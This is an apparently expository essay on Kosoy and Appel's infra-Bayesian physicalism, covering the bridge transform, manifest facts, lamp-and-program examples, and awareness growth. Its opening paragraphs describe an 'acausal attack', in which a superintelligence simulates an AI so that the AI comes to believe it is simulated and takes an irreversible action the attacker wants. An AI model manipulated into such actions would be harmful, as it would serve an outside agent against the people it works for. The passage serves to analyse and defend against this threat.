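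Kosoy and Appel's most speculative worry is a scenario they call an acausal attack. They imagine a Cartesian AI, Kappa, and a superintelligent agent, Mu, who lives in a hypothetical universe. Mu runs simulations of Kappa's situation, designed so that the bridge rule from Mu's universe to Kappa's inputs is very short. If Kappa uses a simplicity prior, it may become almost certain that it is inside one of these simulations. Mu can then make the simulation depart from reality at a well-chosen moment, so that Kappa takes an irreversible action that Mu wants.

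The attack works only if Kappa can predict what Mu wants. If it can, and the true hypothesis is 500 bits longer than Mu's, the true hypothesis starts with a prior probability lower by a factor of $2^{500}$, or about $10^{150}$. Evidence does not close the gap, since both hypotheses fit everything Kappa sees before the chosen moment. Kosoy and Appel claim only that physicalism would remove this initial disadvantage, not that it would make such attacks impossible.

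### Physicalist hypotheses

Orseau and Ring had already tried to remove the boundary in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, but Kosoy says they ran into problems that they did not pursue much further. In Kosoy and Appel's approach, a hypothesis describes the whole world from outside, and the agent then looks for itself in that description.

A physicalist hypothesis is a pair $(\Phi, \Theta)$, where $\Phi$ is a set of physical states. Each hypothesis has its own $\Phi$, so one may use positions of furniture and another quantum fields. A state can also be an entire history of the universe.

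The second part, $\Theta$, is a joint belief about physics and computations. To define it, Kosoy and Appel fix a finite set $R$ of programs and a finite set $\Sigma$ of possible outputs. A computational universe $y$ assigns an output to every program, and

$$\Gamma = \Sigma^R$$

is the set of all such assignments. Ten programs that each output 0 or 1 give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ computational universes. Only one of them lists the correct outputs, but an agent with limited computing power does not know which. Some programs never halt and so have no correct output. Kosoy explains on AXRP that this does no harm. A computational universe assigns them an output anyway, and since nothing the agent observes could ever confirm or refute it, the agent simply stays uncertain.

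The belief $\Theta$ is an ultracontribution on $\Gamma \times \Phi$, and it must contain at least one full probability distribution. Its most important feature is how it connects $\Gamma$ and $\Phi$. For example, if somebody runs a program on a pocket calculator, the agent may not know the program's output or the number on the display, but it knows that they are the same. Without this kind of connection, the physical world would contain no information about computations.

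### Manifest facts

The agent wants to know which programs the world runs. Kosoy and Appel represent the answer as a set $\alpha$ of computational universes that are physically indistinguishable. They call this set the physically manifest facts. Suppose there are just two programs, A and B, and let 01 denote the universe in which A outputs 0 and B outputs 1.

| Manifest facts $\alpha$ | Which computations run |
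|---|---|
| {00} | Both programs run, and both output 0 |
| {00, 01} | A runs and outputs 0; B does not run |
| {00, 11} | Something reveals that the outputs are equal, but not what they are |
| {00, 01, 10, 11} | Neither program runs |

The smaller the set, the more the world has computed. The third row could describe a lamp that lights up exactly when the two outputs agree. Kosoy and Appel use sets of universes because a plain list of programs could not represent a computation that runs only in part or, as here, only in combination with another.

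### The definition

The bridge transform takes the belief $\Theta$ about pairs $(y, x)$, where $x$ is a physical state, and returns a belief $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ about triples $(y, \alpha, x)$. Let $\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma$ be the set of all pairs $(y, \alpha)$ in which $y$ is a member of $\alpha$. By Kosoy and Appel's Definition 1.1, a contribution $\theta$ on these triples belongs to $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ if and only if

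$$\operatorname{supp}\theta \subseteq \mathrm{el}\,\Gamma \times \Phi$$

and, for every map $s: \Gamma \to \Gamma$,

$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\;\chi_{\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma\times\Phi}\;(s \times \mathrm{id})_*\,\theta \;\in\; \Theta.$$

The condition on the support $\operatorname{supp}\theta$, the set of triples with non-zero mass, requires the actual outputs to be consistent with the manifest facts.

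The long condition reads from right to left. The map $s$ replaces each computational universe $y$ with another, $s(y)$, and leaves $\alpha$ and $x$ unchanged. The operator $\chi$ then deletes all mass for which $s(y)$ is not in $\alpha$. Finally, the projection $\mathrm{pr}$ drops $\alpha$, and the original belief must contain the resulting contribution on $\Gamma \times \Phi$.

If the agent changes the outputs of programs in any way that keeps the manifest facts true, the result must be something it already considered possible. If a program does not run, changing its output makes no difference to the physical world, so the changed picture should be as acceptable as the old one. If the program does run, changing its output contradicts a manifest fact, so the definition discards the changed picture.

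*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* restates the long condition as an inequality, which is easier to work with. For every map $s$ and every loss function $g$ on $\Gamma \times \Phi$ with values between 0 and 1,

$$\sum_{\substack{y,\alpha,x\\ s(y)\in\alpha}} \theta(y,\alpha,x)\; g(s(y),x) \;\le\; \max_{\eta\in\Theta}\,\sum_{y,x}\eta(y,x)\,g(y,x).$$

After any permitted change of outputs, no expected loss may exceed the worst case under the original belief.

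### One program and a lamp

Suppose there is one program, with output 0 or 1, and two physical states, "lamp on" and "lamp off". The robot has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output. It believes that the lamp is on with probability 0.7 if the output is 0, and with probability 0.2 if the output is 1. The distributions over on and off are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8). We want to know how likely it is that the program does not run.

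The following contribution puts as much mass as possible on that case, which corresponds to $\alpha = \{0, 1\}$.

| Output | Manifest facts | Lamp | Mass | Mass left if the output changes to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0} | on | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | {0, 1} | on | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | {0, 1} | off | 0.3 | 0.3 |

There are four maps from {0, 1} to itself, and since every row has output 0, each map either leaves the output at 0 or changes it to 1. If the output stays 0, the rows give a probability of 0.7 to the lamp being on and 0.3 to it being off, which matches the robot's belief for output 0. If the output becomes 1, the mass in the top row disappears because 1 is not a member of {0}, leaving 0.2 for "on" and 0.3 for "off". The robot's belief for output 1 gives these states 0.2 and 0.8, and it also includes the remaining contribution because an ultracontribution contains every contribution smaller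 than one of its members. The contribution in the table therefore belongs to the transformed belief, and it gives the program a probability of 0.5 of not running.

No other member puts more mass on the program not running. Mass with manifest facts {0, 1} remains in place under every change of output. If the robot changes every output to 1, at most 0.2 may remain on "lamp on", so the mass there with the program not running is at most 0.2. If it changes every output to 0, the corresponding limit for "lamp off" is 0.3 by the same argument. The limits add up to 0.5, which is the overlap of the two distributions: the sum, over the states, of the smaller of the two probabilities.

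The general result, Proposition 2.6, uses the total variation distance, which for two distributions on a finite set is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Here it is ½(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. If $\phi(0)$ and $\phi(1)$ are the distributions that belong to the two outputs, then

$$\text{highest probability that the program does not run} \;=\; 1 - d_{TV}\big(\phi(0), \phi(1)\big).$$

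| Lamp on if output is 0 | Lamp on if output is 1 | Distance | Highest probability that the program does not run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The lamp is no evidence that the program runs if the two distributions are identical. When they are disjoint, the output can be read from the lamp, and the program certainly runs.

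The robot's probabilities could arise as follows. On half of all evenings, somebody ignores the program and switches the lamp on with probability 0.4. On the other half, a timer runs the program and turns the lamp on if the output is 0 and off if it is 1. The lamp is then on with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7 for output 0, and 0.5 × 0.4 + 0 = 0.2 for output 1. Kosoy and Appel prove that any two distributions can be split in this way into a part that ignores the output and a part that depends on it, and that the second part is never smaller than the total variation distance. It can be larger, because a faulty timer that runs the program every evening but sometimes sets the lamp wrongly could produce the same overall probabilities. The formula therefore gives a maximum probability, not an exact one.

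The calculation needs only the two distributions, so it still works if a state lists the atoms in the lamp instead of "on" or "off", and the answer is still about the program. Once the agent has applied the transform to each hypothesis and dropped the physical states, all its beliefs are about the same set, $\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma$, so it can average them even if the hypotheses started in different ontologies.

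### How the agent finds itself

The agent is a program too. It takes a history of observations and actions as input and outputs the next action. It can know its own source code through quining, a standard programming technique that lets a program obtain a copy of its own text. In Kosoy's example on AXRP, an agent wonders whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers what the world would be like if its program, given a red room as input, chose to raise the left hand, and what would be different if the program chose the right. If the physical world differs between the two cases under the hypothesis, then the world runs the agent's program on that input, which means the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

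This replaces the bridge rule and changes how the agent handles the earlier problems. A hypothesis in which physics depends on a black camera image would now have to single out the agent's program from everything else in the universe, which Kosoy and Appel estimate requires about as many bits as the agent's source code. The agent also no longer assumes that it exists. A hypothesis may describe a world that never runs the agent's program, and the agent can more or less ignore such a world because its actions have no effect there. Hypotheses that make the agent's existence likely, as a theory of its origins should, therefore have more influence on its choices.

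Manifest facts record whether a computation runs but not how many times. A universe with ten copies of the agent in exactly the same situation therefore counts no more than a universe with one, although some people would give it ten times the weight. Kosoy also thinks the number of copies is not well defined. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies, but it is less clear how many copies are running on a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays, or on a computer with thicker wires.

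A sceptic could object that the bridge rule has only been moved, since every hypothesis must still state how outputs relate to physical states. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked how much work it takes to specify that relation, and Kosoy answered that the prior should include all sorts of relations and let the evidence narrow them down. The reply has some force, because bridge rules are long when they have to pick out one camera in one room, and a relation that covers programs in general does not have to do that. But the saving has so far only been argued for, because Kosoy and Appel did not define a simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses, and without one nobody can compare the lengths. Kosoy suggests building such a prior from programs that can consult an outside source of answers, with Knightian uncertainty about what the source will answer.

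### Why the outputs must stay open

The lamp example depends on the robot's complete Knightian uncertainty about the output. Suppose instead that the robot is sure that the output is 0, and that the lamp is on with probability 0.7 whatever the output. The bridge transform then implies that the program runs, although intuitively it might well not, since nothing physical depends on it. If some mass had manifest facts {0, 1}, the map that changes every output to 1 would leave this mass in place and so give output 1 a positive probability, which the original belief rules out. All the mass must therefore have manifest facts {0}, which means that the program runs.

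The argument holds for any number of programs, and *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* gives it in general form. If a belief fixes the outputs of a thousand programs, then $\alpha$ can contain only the one universe with those outputs, and all thousand count as running, even if no machine executes them. Kosoy illustrates this with simple arithmetic, saying that the universe is always running 2 + 2.

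A Bayesian robot that is unsure of the output does a little better. Suppose it gives each output a probability of one half, with the lamp on 70 percent of the time in both cases. Its belief puts 0.35 on "output 0, lamp on" and 0.35 on "output 1, lamp on". If the second share left the output open, changing every output to 0 would add that share to the first and exceed the 0.35 that the belief allows. So the program runs in every member of the transformed belief that has a total mass of 1.

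A member with less mass can avoid the pile-up by keeping only the half with output 0 and leaving the output open. The highest probability that the program does not run is therefore 0.5, compared with 1 under Knightian uncertainty. The gap widens with more programs. If a Bayesian gives equal probability to all 1,024 combinations of outputs of ten programs, the probability that none runs is at most 1/1,024, even if physics depends on none of them. This fits Kosoy's remark that on Bayesian hypotheses "more or less, all programs are always running".

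The same feature raises a doubt about whether manifest facts are objective. If a hypothesis includes some fact about computations, the transform counts that fact as manifest. But a hypothesis is only an agent's belief, so it seems that believing something could make the universe compute it. Kosoy and Appel offer a partial answer. An agent that has learned a fact is part of the physical world, so the fact has a physical trace in the agent's memory. A second agent who knows that the first is rational would have to agree. This answer covers knowledge acquired by reasoning or observation, but not an agent that was certain of something false from the start. In that case, the transform would yield a computation with an output that no correct computation could have. They leave the question open and suggest looking for a theorem under which physicalist agents come to agree on what is manifest.

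### A program can always be running

In the table of distributions, the last column gives the highest probability that the program does not run. The highest probability that it does run is 1 in every row, even where the lamp ignores the output. For example, in the half-and-half case, suppose we take the contribution with masses 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 and replace each {0, 1} with {0}. Changing the output to 1 then deletes everything, leaving the empty contribution, which belongs to every ultracontribution. The modified version therefore passes the test, and in it the program always runs.

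Kosoy and Appel call this property downward closure. It concerns the sets $\alpha$, and is distinct from the rule that an ultracontribution contains every smaller contribution. If a contribution belongs to the transformed belief, so does every contribution made from it by moving mass to smaller sets of manifest facts. A smaller $\alpha$ survives fewer changes of output, so the test can only get easier to pass. At the extreme, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* shows that setting $\alpha$ to the single universe $\{y\}$ turns any member of the agent's original belief into a member of the transformed belief in which every program runs.

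The transform can therefore establish that a program runs, but never that it does not. It can show that a program runs because $\alpha$, the set of manifest facts, can include only outputs that the physical state permits. Suppose the lamp is never on when the output is 1. Then in any state with the lamp on, $\alpha$ can only be {0}, so the program has run.

The asymmetry exists because a closer look at the world may always reveal more computation. For example, the lamp may ignore the program while the timer on the wall hums faintly at a pitch that depends on the program's output. A robot whose states list only "on" and "off" can't represent the hum. If it had concluded that the program does not run, a more detailed description of the same room would prove it wrong. Kosoy and Appel want a finer ontology to add to what the agent knows about computations without ever contradicting it, so they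 accept the asymmetry.

Gergely Szucs encounters this asymmetry in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. The highest probability that the world runs the agent on some history is always 1, because one can always extend the model of the world to include such a copy. He therefore asks for the highest probability that the world does not run it. The highest probabilities of an event and of its opposite need not add up to 1. For the lamp with distributions (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8), they are 0.7 and 0.8, which add up to 1.5. The asymmetry is a bigger problem when the agent's values depend on which programs run, because it then restricts what the agent can want. Kosoy and Appel call this restriction the monotonicity principle.

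### Is this the right definition?

Kosoy and Appel say that the definition is justified mostly by its mathematical properties, and that the idea of freely changing outputs was not what led them to it. Several of these properties are desirable. If the agent treats the manifest facts as the physical states and applies the transform again, it learns nothing new about which programs run. If it knows that one program's output is always the opposite of another's, it can leave the first program out and add it back at the end. It can also take account of a mathematical fact before or after the transform with the same result, as long as it also removes the excluded universes from $\alpha$. These results make the definition look natural, but nobody has proved that it is the only one with these properties.

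The definition requires the test to hold for all maps $s$ from $\Gamma$ to itself, which Szucs finds concise but not fully principled. Each member of $\Gamma$ assigns outputs to separate programs, and an arbitrary map can ignore this structure. With two programs of one bit each there are $4^4 = 256$ maps. Some of them, for example, change the output of A only when B outputs 1, which has no obvious meaning as a change to a computation. Szucs notes that his results mainly use the fact that, for any two universes, some map sends one to the other, so they might still hold if the definition changed. The arguments above for the limit of 0.5 in the lamp example and for the failure with fixed outputs use only maps that send every universe to the same one, so their conclusions would hold under any definition that kept those maps.

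Another problem is that the transform can be discontinuous when the physical states form a continuum. For finite sets it is continuous, so a slight change in the original belief changes the transformed belief only slightly. In the continuous case, the state might be the exact brightness of the lamp, which is 50 if the output is 0 and $50 + 1/n$ if the output is 1. For every $n$, the two outputs lead to different states, so the program certainly runs. In the limit as $n$ grows, the states are the same and the program need not run, so the highest probability that it does not run jumps from 0 to 1. Kosoy and Appel report that a related property, Scott continuity, still seems to hold in infinite spaces. The jump disappears if the brightness fluctuates slightly at random, because the two distributions then overlap more and more as $n$ grows and the probability rises gradually.

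The transform may also be very hard to compute. Ten programs of one bit each give 1,024 computational universes and $2^{1024}$ possible sets of manifest facts, too many for an agent to go through one by one. Kosoy and Appel say the transform's computational complexity still needs study. They also hoped to prove regret bounds for physicalist agents, for instance where an experiment would reveal the true hypothesis with little loss. Without such bounds, the claim that dropping bridge rules lets an agent learn faster remains a conjecture.

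## Is one larger space of possibilities enough?

The bridge transform turns beliefs in different ontologies into beliefs about one subject, namely which programs the world runs. Mitchell Porter, a reader of Gergely Szucs's work on quantum mechanics, didn't see why an agent would need this. He wrote that he would normally think of ontologies as mutually exclusive possibilities, and that a broad enough notion of possibility would include them all. He asked whether the infra-Bayesian agent thinks differently.

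Szucs replied that the translation comes from computationalism rather than from infra-Bayesianism itself. The agent considers which computations each ontology instantiates and bases its loss function on that. One way of doing this uses infra-Bayesianism, because the agent needs Knightian uncertainty about part of the computational universe, including the part about its own source code.

Earlier in the same exchange, Szucs had considered an agent with a single set Φ of all possible states of the universe. This agent could pick a subset of worlds and minimise either its worst-case loss over them or, with a probability for each world, its average loss. His main objection was that the result depends on the choice of Φ and the subset, both of which an agent inside the universe has to construct. He also found it very questionable that the agent would have a loss function on Φ.

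Porter's proposal is about what an agent considers possible, while Szucs's replies are mostly about what the agent wants. So Porter could be right about beliefs even if Szucs is right about losses.

### Joining the state spaces

One set can certainly hold the states of every ontology. If hypothesis $i$ describes the world with states in $\Phi_i$, the disjoint union of the state spaces is

$$\bigsqcup_i \Phi_i = \{(i,x) : x \in \Phi_i\}.$$

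Each member of the union is a state with a label for the hypothesis it comes from. If the robot's furniture ontology has three states and its atomic ontology has a thousand, the union has 1,003. The prior gives each part of the union a weight, and the hypothesis for that part describes how likely its states are. The Bayesian robot can now add probabilities of furniture arrangements to probabilities of atomic arrangements, because every term in the sum is a belief about the same 1,003 states.

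An agent with such a union can form its beliefs about computations in two ways. It can apply the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately and average the results, as Kosoy and Appel's agents do. Or it can mix the hypotheses in the union first and apply the transform once. Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 2.13 shows that the results are the same. If $\Theta_1$ and $\Theta_2$ have disjoint state spaces and weights $p$ and $1-p$, then

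$$\mathrm{Br}\big(p\,\Theta_1 + (1-p)\,\Theta_2\big) = p\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_1) + (1-p)\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_2).$$

This follows from the test that defines the transform. The test changes the outputs of programs but not the physical state, so mass never moves from one part of the union to another. A contribution passes the test for the mixture exactly when its share in each part passes the test for that part's hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel use this result to justify their definition of an agent's total belief. So for beliefs about computations, Porter's larger space works as well as separate treatment.

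### Why the states need labels

The labels matter even when two hypotheses use the same words. Suppose somebody has wired a program to the lamp, and the robot doesn't know how. Under the first hypothesis, $\Theta_1$, the lamp is on exactly when the program outputs 1, and under the second, $\Theta_2$, it is on exactly when the program outputs 0. Kosoy and Appel write such cases as pairs of digits, here the output followed by the lamp, with 1 for "on". So $\Theta_1$ allows the pairs 00 and 11, and $\Theta_2$ allows 01 and 10. Under each hypothesis, there is complete Knightian uncertainty about which of its two pairs is the case. Either way the lamp reveals the output, so the program certainly runs.

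Since both hypotheses describe the lamp as on or off, the robot might put them in a shared state space and mix them equally. A contribution could put half its mass on "lamp off" and half on "lamp on", leaving the output open in both halves. The test sets the output to 0 or 1 and checks whether the mixture allows the result.

| Output set to | Half with the lamp off | Half with the lamp on |
|---|---|---|
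| 0 | 00, which $\Theta_1$ allows | 01, which $\Theta_2$ allows |
| 1 | 10, which $\Theta_2$ allows | 11, which $\Theta_1$ allows |

In both rows, half of the mass fits $\Theta_1$ and the other half fits $\Theta_2$, as an equal mixture requires. The contribution therefore passes, so the probability that the program doesn't run can be 1, even though each hypothesis alone implies that it runs.

The contribution passes only because the half with the lamp off counts as a case of $\Theta_1$ in the first row and of $\Theta_2$ in the second. In the disjoint union, each half has a fixed label. The state "lamp off, first wiring" is compatible only with the output 0, so its manifest facts must be {0}. The same reasoning applies to the other three states, and the highest probability that the program does not run is 0.

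With unequal weights the shared space loses less. If $\Theta_1$ has weight $p$, the highest probability that the program does not run is twice the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, which is 0.6 for $p = 0.7$ and 0.2 for $p = 0.9$. Proposition 2.12 covers the general case:

$$p\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_1) + (1-p)\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_2) \;\subseteq\; \mathrm{Br}\big(p\,\Theta_1 + (1-p)\,\Theta_2\big).$$

A larger set is a less informative belief, so mixing hypotheses in a shared space can remove but not add information about which programs run.

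The shared space correctly represents that somebody who sees only the lamp, and thinks each wiring equally likely, learns nothing about the output. But the wiring is part of the world too, and anyone who opened the switch box could work out the output from the wiring and the lamp together. The label records the wiring, so "lamp on" under the first hypothesis and "lamp on" under the second are different states, and the union doesn't record that they have anything in common.

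### What the union leaves out

This becomes a problem once the robot has a goal. A loss function on a disjoint union consists of a separate loss function for each part. The robot came with a loss function for furniture. The union doesn't determine the losses in the atomic part, because any choice is consistent with the furniture part.

Someone who knew how to rank the atomic states would still have to decide how much they matter compared with furniture states. Suppose the furniture hypothesis has weight 0.6 and the atomic hypothesis has weight 0.4, and the robot is deciding whether to lock the door.

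| | Loss under furniture | Loss under atoms | Total | Total if atomic losses are halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the door | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Leave it unlocked | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

Halving every loss in the atomic part leaves the robot's preferences within that part unchanged, but it reverses the decision. The robot therefore needs a common scale for losses across the parts, which the union does not provide. If the loss depends on which computations run, as Szucs proposes, a single loss function covers every part.

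The union also makes the furniture and atomic hypotheses mutually exclusive. The weights add up to 1 and each state has exactly one label, so the robot can become more confident in its atomic hypothesis only by becoming less confident in its furniture hypothesis. But the chair is made of atoms, and both hypotheses may be true, as is often the case with incomplete hypotheses. The intersection of two hypotheses' sets represents the claim that both are true. When their state spaces are disjoint, the sets share only the empty contribution, which has no mass anywhere, so an agent that uses the union cannot express this claim.

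This affects what the robot believes about computations. Suppose again that the lamp's behavior does not depend on a program's output, but the pitch of the wall timer's hum does. The furniture hypothesis describes only the lamp, so it allows the probability that the program does not run to be as high as 1. The atomic hypothesis also describes the hum, so the highest probability it allows is 0. If the robot gives the two hypotheses equal weight, it arrives at 0.5. But if the furniture hypothesis is a less detailed account of the same room, the answer should be 0, because the atomic hypothesis determines whether the program runs, which the furniture hypothesis leaves open.

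Duplicates raise a similar problem. Philosophers of physics discuss theories, such as electrostatics, that have two equivalent formulations referring to different entities. A robot that gives equal weight to its furniture hypothesis and to each formulation gives electrostatics a total weight of ⅔, only because the theory is counted twice.

Kosoy and Appel's agents don't avoid all of this. They also have a prior whose weights add up to 1, and it can include both a theory and a less detailed version of it. Their advantage is that the bridge transform turns all hypotheses into beliefs about the same set. The agents can then check whether one belief implies another, and can intersect two beliefs to represent that both hold.

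### Coarse and fine descriptions

Two of Kosoy and Appel's results describe how these beliefs relate when one ontology is a more detailed version of another. Let $t$ be a map that sends each fine state to the coarse state it belongs to, as when many arrangements of atoms all count as "lamp on". Let $\Theta$ be a belief about outputs and fine states. Proposition 2.10 is

$$(\mathrm{id}\times t)_*\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta) \;\subseteq\; \mathrm{Br}\big((\mathrm{id}\times t)_*\,\Theta\big).$$

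On the left, the agent applies the bridge transform to the detailed description and then forgets the detail, while on the right it forgets the detail before applying the transform. The left side is the smaller set, so it is at least as informative. The proof uses only the fact that changing the outputs and merging physical states do not interfere with each other. So anything that passes the test in the fine ontology still passes after the states are merged.

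Suppose the lamp is on with probability 0.7 if the program outputs 0 and 0.6 if it outputs 1. The timer hums high with probability 0.1 if the output is 0 and 0.9 if it is 1, independently of the lamp. As with the earlier lamp, the highest probability that the program does not run is the overlap of the two distributions, which is found by taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each outcome and adding these up.

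| State | If output is 0 | If output is 1 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, low hum | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| On, high hum | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Off, low hum | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Off, high hum | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.03 |

The overlap is 0.2. A robot that can't hear the hum merges the first two rows and the last two. It gets 0.7 against 0.6 for "on" and 0.3 against 0.4 for "off", so the overlap rises to 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. Merging can't reduce the overlap, because the smaller of two sums is at least the sum of the smaller terms.

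Some details give the agent no new information about computations. Suppose the lamp is on with probability 0.7 for output 0 and 0.2 for output 1, and when on, it glows warm or cold with equal probability. The probabilities of "warm", "cold" and "off" are then 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3 for output 0, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for output 1. The overlap is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5, the same as for a lamp without colours. In general, if the fine state depends on computations only through the coarse state, the finer ontology gives the agent exactly the same beliefs about which programs run (Proposition 2.11). Once the robot knows whether the lamp is on, it can fill in the colour without evaluating any more programs.

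These results about beliefs hold even if nobody has found the map $t$. If the furniture hypothesis is a coarse version of the atomic one, the two transformed beliefs are nested even if the robot doesn't know the map from atoms to furniture. The results also apply to duplicates, such as two formulations of electrostatics that match state for state. Such formulations have a map in each direction, so each transformed belief contains the other and the two are equal. The agent can then see that they make the same claims about computations, though it still has to decide what to do with the extra weight.

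Two beliefs can be nested even if neither hypothesis refines the other. For example, a hypothesis about a lamp and a hypothesis about a clock can imply the same things about which programs run, though neither is a coarse version of the other. Finding nested beliefs therefore gives an agent evidence, but not proof, that one hypothesis refines the other.

Szucs relies on refinement in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. He starts with finite sets of possible measurements on the universe and treats each larger set as a finer description. The final belief is the intersection of the beliefs from all the finite sets. This makes sense only because a finer description never contradicts what the agent concluded from a coarser one.

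A related idea appears in the philosophy of science. *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction* (Gyenis, 2025) proposes that one theory supervenes on another if the empirical structure of the second refines that of the first. In this sense, a theory of furniture could supervene on a theory of atoms, and no one would have to choose between them.

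### Savage's grand world

The agent could also build a larger space by refinement, looking for one ontology so detailed that all the others are coarse versions of it, instead of placing the ontologies side by side. The statistician Leonard Savage described this arrangement in 1954. In his account, an everyday decision takes place in a "small world" that ignores most distinctions, and each state of a small world is a set of states of a "grand world" that ignores none.

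Such a space avoids both of the union's problems. A furniture description and an atomic description can now both be true, because "chair at the table" is a set of atomic states. The robot can also keep its furniture losses by giving each fine state the loss of the coarse state it maps to.

However, even the grand world doesn't guarantee that the losses are right. In a small world, what looks like a single outcome may be worth different amounts in different circumstances. Suppose rain has a probability of ½, and an umbrella is worth 3 if it rains and 1 if it doesn't. A bet that pays an umbrella if it rains is worth 1.5, and one that pays an umbrella if it doesn't is worth 0.5. The first bet is worth three times as much as the second, so someone who assumes the umbrella has a single value will conclude that the bettor gives rain a probability of ¾. Savage knew that probabilities derived from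 a small world can differ in this way from those of the grand world, but he had no general method for telling when they do. Similarly, a robot that assigns the same loss to every atomic arrangement that counts as "chair at the table" may be ignoring a difference its designers care about, such as whether the chair is on fire.

The greater difficulty is that no agent has the grand world. Savage himself thought it ridiculous to demand that people plan their whole lives in it. An agent that needed the finest possible description would need a hypothesis too large for it to compute, which is the problem that the argument about realizability started from. It would also need the maps from the finest ontology to all the others, including an entry for the heap of sawdust. Since the agent can't build the grand world, which would relate everything, it is left with the other version of Porter's idea,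 the disjoint union, which it can always build but which doesn't relate the parts to one another.

### Ontologies that nobody has thought of yet

Both versions assume that someone can list the ontologies in advance, which real agents can't do. In 1700 nobody could have assigned a weight to a theory of quantum fields, or even said what such a theory would be about. Philosophers and economists call it "awareness growth" when an agent starts to consider a possibility it had never thought of.

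The best-known rule for this comes from *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013). When new states appear, the old ones keep their relative probabilities, just as the remaining states do when a Bayesian rules some out. Suppose the robot thinks the chair is at the table with probability 0.5, by the window with probability 0.3, and out of the room with probability 0.2. It then realises that somebody could turn the chair into sawdust, and gives this a probability of 0.1. The old probabilities shrink to 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. If the robot later rules out sawdust, Bayes' rule restores the original numbers. Another of Karni and Vierø's axioms keeps the agent's attitude to risk fixed. The agent's ranking of lotteries with known probabilities must not depend on which acts it is considering.

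In their model, a state assigns a consequence to every available act, so two acts and two consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence adds new states next to the old ones, for a total of nine. This kind of growth is usually called expansion, and it corresponds to the disjoint union version of the larger space. Discovering a third act instead splits each of the four original states in two, for a total of eight. This is usually called refinement, and it corresponds to the grand world version.

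Critics of the rule, including the philosophers Anna Mahtani, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, argue that becoming aware of something can change the relative probabilities of old possibilities. Suppose the robot has only ever thought of people moving the chair, and considers "at the table" and "by the window" equally likely. It then realizes that an animal might move the chair, gives this a probability of ½, and expects an animal to leave the chair by the window in 80 percent of cases. The probability of "by the window" rises to ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.65, although the robot has observed nothing new. Reverse Bayesianism would keep it at 0.5. The critics seem right that this change is reasonable, and a move from furniture to atoms would create many more occasions for such changes.

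A discovery can also eliminate old possibilities. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the rule so that discovering new consequences may rule out states the agent had considered possible. A change of ontology often works like this. Chemists once took seriously the idea that heat was a fluid. When they came to understand heat as molecular motion, they dropped the possible arrangements of the fluid altogether rather than giving each one a lower probability.

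An agent can also prepare for what it can't yet describe by reserving some probability for "something I haven't thought of", which philosophers call a catch-all proposition. Karni and Vierø (2016) model agents who expect to make discoveries they cannot currently imagine. These agents have a belief about how likely they are to discover an unknown consequence, and they assign a utility to such consequences even though none may exist.

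Many philosophers distrust catch-alls because it seems uniquely difficult to justify a probability for a proposition whose content nobody knows. They count this against the view that awareness grows by refinement, which they take to be the only view that needs a catch-all. In a chapter of *Beliefs About the Unobserved* on awareness growth, de Canson (2020) disputes both claims. She defends a norm she calls humility, under which agents should not be completely certain of anything they have not observed. A humble agent needs a catch-all even if its awareness never grows, so needing one is not a special problem for refinement. She also doubts that propositions with transparent content can be clearly separated from those with opaque content.

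De Canson's first argument is persuasive, but her second is less helpful to anyone who has to choose a credence. Elsewhere in her thesis, she argues that there are attractions to the view that no coherent credence about the unobserved is better justified than any other. On that view, the catch-all is indeed no worse off than other propositions, but only because none of them has special support.

An infra-Bayesian agent can represent the catch-all, the hypothesis that the truth is something it hasn't thought of, as complete Knightian uncertainty about computations and manifest facts. It then doesn't need to assign probabilities to observations under that hypothesis. The catch-all still needs a prior weight, but as with the meteor, that weight doesn't affect the agent's choice if the worst case is equally bad for every policy. Representing the catch-all this way avoids arbitrary numbers, but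 it gives the agent no reason to look for the missing theory or to act more carefully while it lacks that theory.

Physicalism offers more help once the agent has a new ontology. When someone proposes quantum fields, the agent adds a hypothesis with a new state space. The set of programs doesn't have to change, so the transformed belief is about the same computations as before, and a loss function defined on computations still applies. The agent must still decide how much weight to give the new hypothesis. In principle, a simplicity prior over every hypothesis the agent could write down would include quantum fields from the start, and an agent with unlimited computing power would never become aware of anything new. A real agent has examined only a few of these hypotheses, and nobody has worked out how a physicalist agent should redistribute its weights when it thinks of another.

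### Computations as the common space

All these hypotheses are about $\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma$, the set of pairs of a computational universe and the manifest facts. A reader asked Kosoy what the physical states contribute if the agent drops them in the end. She answered that the physical states were not meant to solve the problem of relating ontologies. The theory solves that problem by treating computations and manifest facts as the correct ontology, into which other ontologies have to be translated.

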